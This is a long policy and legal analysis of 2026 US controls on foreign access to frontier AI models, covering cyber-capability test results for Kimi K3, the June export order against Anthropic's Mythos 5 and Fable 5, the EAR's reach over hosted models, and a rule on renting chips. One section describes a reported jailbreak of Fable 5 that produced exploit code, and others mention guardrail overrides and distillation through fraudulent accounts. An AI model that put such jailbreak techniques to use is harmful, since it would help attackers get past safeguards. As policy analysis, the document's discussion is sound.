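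The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December. Until they do, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign party. An ordinary sale of API access does not fall into any of these categories. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing within a week of the announcement. If so, the interim system has served more to record transfers than to prevent them.

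### Whether the user can get it elsewhere

Export-control specialists call this problem foreign availability. A restriction achieves little if the restricted user can get a comparable service from a supplier in another country or from an open-weight model. To be comparable, the alternative must be similar in price, reliability and safeguards, and in the capability that caused the concern. For example, a foreign model that writes excellent French but cannot break into networks does not undermine a restriction meant to prevent network intrusion.

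The best-documented comparison concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

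One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to progress from reproducing a crash to the most serious outcome, running any code it chooses on the target. The other test was the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American models' average ExploitBench score comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

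| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to the point of running any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 didn't finish any exploit, but it scored 32% because the benchmark also gives credit for earlier stages. It did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24% and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

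On these figures, restricting the best American models in July would have withheld a capability that Kimi K3 could not replace. An attacker who needed a finished browser exploit would have been much worse off without those models, but one who wanted to get into a small, poorly defended company network might have managed with Kimi K3 and a few attempts.

The testers attached several caveats. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern one piece of software, so its margin of error is wide. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was built with a route to the end. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

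The testers did not run the American models with their safeguards on, but an ordinary foreign customer gets them that way. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore probably overstates what a hostile customer would lose by switching from a public American service to Kimi K3, though it is unclear by how much.

The gap has changed since July, when AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a later open model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new and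 better-protected simulated networks. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Mythos 5 was one of two models that the US government briefly barred foreigners from using in June. If that order had stayed in force, it would have denied foreign users this level of network-attack ability for about five months, after which they could have downloaded a comparable model. Closed models have since become more capable, so a new restriction would withhold newer abilities, probably for a similar length of time.

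A five-month gap can still be useful. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders with the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. But the gap is much less useful to defenders who are denied access to those models, which is a problem for any restriction that treats all foreigners alike.

Price also matters when deciding what to restrict. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier in performance,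 and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price buyers want. Foreign customers cut off from American models could use the same Chinese models and would have more reason to do so.

One objection is that foreign availability depends partly on the restriction itself. The committee believes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If it is right, selling access helps create the substitute that later makes a restriction pointless, and withholding the best models would slow its development. But Chinese labs collected most of their answers from Claude through false accounts, despite a ban that already covered them. Shutting out honest customers in Canada or Japan would have done little to prevent this. Limits on collecting answers in bulk seem much better suited to the problem.

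### Three levels of access

Once a capability passes these tests, the provider or government can offer it to everyone with safeguards, limit it to vetted partners, or deny it to all foreigners. The US government tried versions of all three in June 2026.

General access with safeguards does the most good for ordinary users and keeps foreign customers on a service where the provcan watch for misuse and repair its filters. One example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. Within days, reports that users could override the guardrails led the government to intervene. No filter is perfect, so whoever chooses this level of access accepts that some attackers will get through. That risk is easier to accept when the same attackers could use an open-weight model anyway.

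Restricting the strongest models to a vetted group lets people who can repair software use them before people who want to break it do. In April, Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, and the model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. People without access still benefit when the makers of their software fix such flaws. But organizations outside the group, such as a regional bank or a foreign hospital, can't use the model to protect their own code.

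The executive order of 2 June created a route to such staged releases. Developers may show the government an advanced model before releasing it, and officials have up to 30 days to review it for cybersecurity and other national-security risks. The order explicitly states that this is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement. Later that month the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns.

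This approach is quick, delays the developer by weeks rather than shutting it out of a market, and leaves room to include foreign defenders. But outsiders cannot tell how the choices are made. HSF Kramer noted in late June that the government had published neither the procedures nor the definition of a covered model, and questioned how voluntary the review was, given that the government had just shown it could impose export controls at short notice. A company that is not on the approved list has no published standard to meet. Vetting also requires the provider to know who its customers really are.

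If all foreign access is denied, officials don't have to judge each customer separately. A blanket ban could also stop a hostile state from getting the model through a respectable-looking company in a friendly country, if the provider can tell who is foreign. It makes most sense when the possible harm is very large and the model has no close substitute. But it doesn't stop domestic attackers, and in June it cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, who had no remedy under their contracts. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the effect on its business.

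*Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a country that depends on American models for its cyber defence can lose them in days, so it should keep open-weight models in reserve. Many foreign governments probably reached the same conclusion. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. A ban on foreign access may therefore give the United States a lead of a few months but move allied customers to models that it can neither monitor nor withdraw.

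For hacking ability, a stage of vetted access that includes foreign defenders and has a fixed end date seems the best of the three options. The government could base the end date on how long open-weight models take to catch up, which AISI and Epoch AI already measure. A 30-day review is short by that standard, and an indefinite restriction is too long. The same timetable might be wrong for help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A much longer and stricter restriction would be easier to justify where open-weight models are years behind or defenders could do little with the extra time.

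## Deciding whether access to a hosted model is an export

A government that wants to restrict a capability needs a law that allows it to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models three days after the company released them. It is doubtful whether the EAR apply to someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer, and no court has ruled on this.

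If using a hosted model counts as an export, BIS can demand a licence for any foreign customer of any American AI service, by private letter and with immediate effect. If it does not, BIS can still control the model file, and perhaps some of the answers, but it needs authority from Congress to control access.

### The legal test

The EAR cover "items", meaning goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint. To decide whether an export has taken place, a lawyer asks whether there is an item subject to the EAR, whether it is technology or software, and whether anyone has sent it abroad or released it to a foreign person.

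A file of model weights is an item on almost any reading. It does not need its own entry on the control list, because the EAR also cover unlisted items in the United States. But the EAR do not control services as such, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule behind the current definitions. The two exceptions are that Americans need a licence to help with certain missile, biological and chemical weapons work, and that nobody may service an item involved in a violation.

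*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, suggests that an exception for published software might have exempted Anthropic from the EAR entirely. That seems optimistic, because the 2016 rule treats software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Hundreds of millions of people could use Anthropic's model, but none of them had a copy to share.

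The difference between technology and software matters mainly inside the United States. A release to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. The current text of the deemed export rule, on the BIS website, excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. A company in Boston can therefore give a compiled program to a visiting German engineer without making a deemed export, but it exports software if it emails the same program to Berlin.

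Model weights are hard to classify under this scheme. Like object code, they are meant for machines and make no sense to a human reader. But BIS classified them as technology when it briefly put them on the control list, and most lawyers assume that a foreign employee who can inspect them has received technology.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. In the 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing a piece of equipment briefly may reveal nothing about how to make it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Some companies wanted the definition to specify that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology, but BIS replied that the intent was already clear.

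Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks a model running in Virginia to summarise a lease. The weights stay in Virginia, and she never inspects them. She sends the lease across the border and receives a summary, which is not technology in the export-control sense. On an ordinary reading of the rules, nobody has exported anything controlled.

### What BIS told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had reached much the same view of earlier cloud services. In October 2008, a company asked whether the EAR applied to renting out computing capacity over the internet. The bureau replied the following January that they did not, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

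Under the opinion, a provider could still be exporting technology if it sent customers non-public manuals explaining how to use the system. It also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. If a customer exported the data produced by the computing, BIS did not regard the provider as the exporter.

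In a second opinion, issued in 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need a deemed-export licence for foreign IT staff who maintain its systems and might see customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two opinions covered only a few situations and put the burden of compliance on the user instead of the provider. Two years later, BIS was still the only major US export agency with formal guidance on cloud computing, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

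The closest precedent for a hosted model is the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It concerned an online shop whose customers used programs on the shop's servers without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government and the program was encryption software that would have needed a licence to be sent abroad. But it added that there "may be export of technology in this context".

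That remark matters more for a language model than for most programs. In the services BIS had considered, the user supplied data and got it back in processed form. A language model can answer a one-line question with a page of technical instructions that the user did not have before. The opinions therefore strongly support the view that using a hosted program is not an export of the program, but they do not settle whether a particular answer might be an export of technology.

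The three letters do not bind BIS forever. Each one answers a single company based on the facts it gave, and the 2009 letter says that different facts may lead to different obligations. Still, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that companies across the industry have relied on all three and that BIS has left them on its website.

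### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

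This was an is-informed letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS usually uses such letters to tell a chip or equipment maker privately that it needs a licence to deal with particular Chinese companies, and a public rule often follows. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

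Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, pointed out that users signed up with an email address and were not asked their nationality, and that a virtual private network can hide a user's location. Checking users' nationality would still have left a gap, because the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

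The shutdown cut off foreign defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own supply.

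On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all American, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter allowed Lutnick to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For several days, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was therefore returning to use while the safer Fable 5 was still off. That makes sense if the government cared most about knowing who the users were.

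Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after he had imposed them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
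- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government testing. The letter was about two existing models, but it also gave the government some influence over future ones without a public rule or a licence decision.

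### The two legal grounds

The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that he feared this could happen in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

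Neither ground clearly applies. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

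Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not necessarily need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right for a letter under section 744.22(b). His answer is weaker for the other ground, because the lawmakers were asking about a procedure attached to the statute, not BIS's usual practice for letters.

The military-intelligence ground fits the order poorly because the section concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered ordinary users worldwide, such as a nurse in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on such grounds. The government could reply that a Chinese agency would not sign up under its own name, and the networks that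 resell Claude to users in China show that middlemen are a real problem. This supports checking customers more carefully, but it does little to explain why Canadian or British security teams known to Anthropic needed a licence.

BIS can restrict the export of an item subject to the EAR for many reasons, but both grounds also depend on there being such an item and an export of it, which the letter did not establish.

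### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government and Anthropic agree that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had bypassed its safeguards, but they disagree about almost everything else. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to oppose the release.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version, which law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises in Lawfare, a legal website. He said a highly credible partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. In Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the order, an official gave a slightly different version, saying that the jailbreak concerned Mythos and that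 the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June the company added that one test had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

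That is good evidence that the reported results were not unusually dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, since a jailbreak that yields a minor exploit in one test might yield a more serious one in another. Anthropic says the jailbreak did not expose any of Mythos's special abilities, and that American government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published its own evidence. Kessler told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and referred to the government's risk assessment, but did not produce it.

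A third explanation, from reporting mentioned in Hoefer's article in Tech Policy Press, is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That reporting relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company. If officials did have this fear, it would explain why they chose an export control. Export controls are a strange remedy for a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

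Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says it stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. The classifier reduced this specific risk for domestic and foreign users alike. Switching a model off also stops people from misusing it, so the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, is too dismissive of an emergency measure when it calls the ban irrelevant to AI cyber risk. CEPA blames that risk partly on the many exploitable flaws in commercial software. However, the classifier, not the nationality rule, made it possible to switch Fable 5 back on.

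### What was the export?

In the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) sets out three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, some of its outputs, or any access to the running model. Who needs a licence depends on which of these is controlled.

| What BIS controls | When an export happens | Who needs permission to receive it | Main difficulty |
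|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A copy leaves the country, or a foreign person in the United States inspects them | Foreign data centres and some foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular outputs | The model sends controlled information to a foreign person | Users who ask for that information | The provider has to recognise it before the answer goes out |
| Access itself | A foreign person uses the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as no export |

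#### The weights

Weights fit most easily into export law because they are a file that someone can send or inspect. If Anthropic copies them to a server in Ireland, it has exported them. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights is probably a release.

An export control on weights would not stop a foreign customer from using a model hosted in the United States. Rozenshtein warns that it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people who would have to repair the safeguards. Over time, the control would also make hiring from abroad harder for American AI companies.

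BIS had no active control on model weights because it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown adds that even this rule covered only weights. If the June letter meant the model as a whole, it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, when the word cannot have meant AI models of this kind.

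#### Particular outputs

An answer sent from Virginia to Toronto has left the United States. If it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, it may well be an export of technology, whether or not the user has seen inside the model. This theory is consistent with the 2014 opinion, in which BIS left open the possibility of exporting technology through a cloud service.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would cover a small part of what people ask hosted models to produce. A lease summary is clearly outside the rules. An explanation of encryption taken from a public textbook most likely is too, since published information is not subject to the EAR. Detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool are much more likely to be covered. The control list has for some years included certain intrusion tools and related technology, with exceptions for people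 who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. A provider would have to distinguish attackers' requests from defenders' requests, which is equally hard for lawyers and request filters.

The June letter did not take this route. It named two models, but no outputs and no controlled items that those outputs would help someone build. The Harvard essay also objects that the dangerous answer does not exist yet when a customer opens an account, so the government would be restricting potential access to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

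Rozenshtein gives the government's best available reply, which is that BIS might have to block all foreign access as a precaution if the filters cannot reliably stop the controlled answers. The legality of a blanket ban would then depend on how well the filters work, which was the point Anthropic and the government disputed. The ban would also become harder to justify once the filters improved, which fits the events of 30 June fairly well.

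#### Access itself

The order as a whole makes sense only as a control on access. The practical argument for such a control is also the strongest, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a model's answers does not need its weights. If the model can help it break into a power company's network, the harm is the same wherever the processors are.

But this is a reason to change the law and does not show that the present law covers access. An account lets the customer use the model without revealing its weights, architecture or source code. The 2009 and 2014 opinions also suggest that access is not covered, as does the 2016 statement that the EAR do not generally control services. The House of Representatives apparently agreed, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items.

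The Harvard essay considers whether the government could instead have used its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services. It finds problems with that approach too, including a statutory protection for "informational materials". Those powers come from a different statute, so they do not help show that access is a release under the EAR.

### Distillation and object code

The government's best remaining argument is that access to a model can transfer the model itself through distillation. On this view, serving Claude to a distiller amounts to gradually releasing Claude's technology through its answers.

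The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. An engineer who has a compiled program, or object code, can sometimes reconstruct something like its source code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports. If the chance of reconstructing source code does not make providing a compiled program a release, then the chance of distilling a model should not make a chat session one. The comparison is stronger because the customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, while the engineer receives the whole program.

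The reply is stronger inside the United States than across the border, where sending object code is an ordinary export of software. Distillation is also more than a theoretical possibility. Someone who collects answers on the scale that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is plainly trying to acquire the model's abilities. A court that looked only at such a customer might accept that the answers, taken together, reveal technology.

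Even then, the argument would not justify licensing every foreign user. A developer who asks for help with one program learns almost nothing about how to reproduce the model. At most, the argument supports a rule against collecting answers in bulk, or against serving customers the provider knows are distilling the model.

Another problem with applying the release rule to Anthropic is that it puts the duty to get permission on whoever causes a release by using passwords or other access information. In 2016 BIS gave the example of a hacker who takes technology from a database, in which the hacker is responsible rather than the database's unwitting owner. If collecting answers through fraudulent accounts counts as a release, the Chinese labs look more like the hacker and Anthropic more like the owner, at least until Anthropic knows what a customer is doing and keeps serving that customer.

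### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. It had been building Fable 5 into its software for drafting and managing legal cases. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

Legion mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company said the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and claimed a contractual right to use the model. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion also argued that no existing classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. That last argument is not decisive, because an is-informed letter can apply to an unlisted item. The harder question for the government was whether Legion's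 developers had received an item at all.

The 2018 Act also makes such a challenge harder, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for how American courts review agencies. A challenger therefore cannot win just by showing that Commerce acted hastily or explained itself badly. A claim that Commerce had no authority to act is one of the few still available.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case once foreign access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic, which had more at stake than any customer, complied and negotiated. That was probably the quickest way to restore access to its models, but it means no court has ruled on the government's reading of "export".

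### The power since June

No second order of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. The government has been able to secure a developer's cooperation without one. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced the staggered release of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal.

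Kessler acknowledged the connection when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme, answering that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that expects an is-informed letter if it refuses a voluntary review has a strong reason to agree, regardless of how its lawyers think a court would eventually rule.

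A provider should control who can copy or inspect its model weights and which countries it sends them to, because a court would probably treat sharing weights in these ways as an export. It should also watch for model answers that amount to controlled technical information. Ordinary access by a foreign customer probably needs no export licence unless the government sends the provider a letter requiring one. A provider that receives such a letter can contest it only by risking penalties or keeping the model switched off during the litigation.

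Mayer Brown suggests that a government wanting to use export law again could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS could publish the technical features that cause concern, so every developer would know whether its models were covered. This would answer the complaint that Commerce had singled out Anthropic, but BIS would still need a new law or a favourable court ruling to treat access as an export.

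### European and British law

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines "export" more broadly. The term includes sending software or technology abroad electronically, and also "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. British law keeps similar wording from an earlier EU regulation. The obvious case is a company that puts a controlled file on a server and lets someone in another country download it.

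It is less clear that this covers a user who can run a program but cannot obtain a copy. The company has arguably made the software available to that user. But the regulation refers to making the software available, not its results, and a company that hosts a model does not transfer it. A European government that wanted to restrict hosted access for customers abroad would have a somewhat better legal text to rely on than BIS does, though still not a clear one.

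A European version of the June letter would have less effect on foreigners inside the country that issued it. Neither the EU nor the United Kingdom has a general deemed-export rule based on nationality, although both restrict some technical assistance connected with weapons. A French developer that received such a letter from its government might have to cut off a customer in Toronto, but a Canadian engineer in its Paris office could keep using the model.

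## Licensing rented computing power

An operator that rents out processors is in much the same legal position as a company that hosts a model. It sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so under BIS's 2009 opinion it exports nothing. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the chips instead. Anyone who ships an advanced chip abroad, or puts one that is already abroad to a new use, needs a licence if they know it will help supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

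The rule does not treat remote access as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that it does. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud services but not entirely overturned it. A condition on chips gives BIS leverage over a data centre in Jakarta, because the operator needs American technology, but not over a service that runs on chips nobody has exported.

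### Who needs a licence

Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and plans to rent them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI lab.

The rule covers the control-list entries for advanced AI chips and for servers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately, as Morrison Foerster explain. BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence". The rule applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Foreign products with only a little American content normally fall outside the EAR, but the new rule removes that allowance for foreign servers containing these chips.

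It also covers the customer. Coverage depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the subsidiary's Singapore address is irrelevant. Buying through a Malaysian reseller would not avoid the rule, which applies to "direct or indirect" access. A Chinese-founded company that moves its headquarters abroad, as Manus did, and has no Chinese parent appears to fall outside the rule. It can still expect questions, because BIS wants data centres and exporters to investigate any ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

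A seller's duty depends on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that has read news reports about the operator's Chinese tenant cannot claim ignorance, but one that asked sensible questions and received convincing but false answers is in a much better position.

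If the seller does know, it must apply for a licence, and BIS will consider the application case by case. Some direct sales are treated more strictly. The January rule on sales to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The B200 is well above that TPP limit and still faces a presumption of denial. So on paper, a Chinese lab has a better chance of getting permission to rent B200s in Johor than to buy them, even though BIS describes the remote-access rule as bringing rentals into line with shipments.

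If the operator had bought the chips for a Japanese bank and the Chinese lab took over the lease a year later, the chips would stay in the same racks. But the EAR also cover an "in-country transfer", which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS has made supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies a controlled end use, so the new lease counts as a transfer and the operator needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. This is the closest the rule comes to regulating the rental service directly.

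The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see, is sensible enough as policy but awkward to apply, because it depends on what the chips are doing. The same processors could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, does both. An operator that rents chips to such a company would have to monitor the jobs, which operators often cannot do, or accept the customer's promise.

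### What fits under the line

The control applies when a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. A chip's rating comes from a simple multiplication:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. TPP excludes this speedup.

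| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips a data centre can supply without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200, sold in racks of 72 | 40,000 | 300, or four full racks |

The Jakarta cluster that INF Tech rented far exceeds the threshold. Its 32 racks would hold 2,304 chips at 72 per rack, which matches the reported figure of about 2,300. At 40,000 TPP per chip, the total is about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. At the lower B200 rating, it would still be about 83 million.

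The threshold seems to allow much more when the customer wants to run a model. DeepSeek published figures for a day of its service in February 2025, covering its website, app and API. The service used an average of about 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same TPP but slower links between chips. These chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the same rate, 758 chips could process about 254 billion input tokens a day and generate about 70 billion output tokens. That is enough for 140 million answers of 500 tokens each, or for about fifty projects like the livestream selling in Addis Ababa.

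This estimate is rough. DeepSeek could reuse earlier work for more than half of its input tokens, and its model used only 37 billion parameters per token. A much larger model would produce fewer answers, while better software since early 2025 would produce more. The type of chip also matters, because memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text and TPP does not account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory over 40% faster, so 758 H200s can usually serve more people than 758 H100s. BIS's January rule on sales includes a memory limit, but the data-centre threshold does not.

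At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model using 10^26 operations, the training threshold in China's draft export rule. But DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which 758 H800s could complete in about five months.

The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models, a modest one to training a model like V3, and hardly any obstacle to serving a popular model. BIS says it wants to prevent Chinese companies from training or running advanced models on these chips. If that is the goal, 12 million is too high. A threshold a tenth as large would restrict inference more effectively, but it would apply to any Chinese customer renting ten ordinary eight-chip servers, and BIS would have to process far more applications.

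The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer has at once, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A customer that rents 758 H100s for a year stays under the threshold with about 6.6 million chip-hours, while one that rents 1,000 for a day exceeds it with 24,000. Someone trying to limit what a rival can build would care more about total chip-hours.

### Splitting the work

The obvious way to stay under a threshold is to rent computing power from several places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link data centers, so they can be in different cities.

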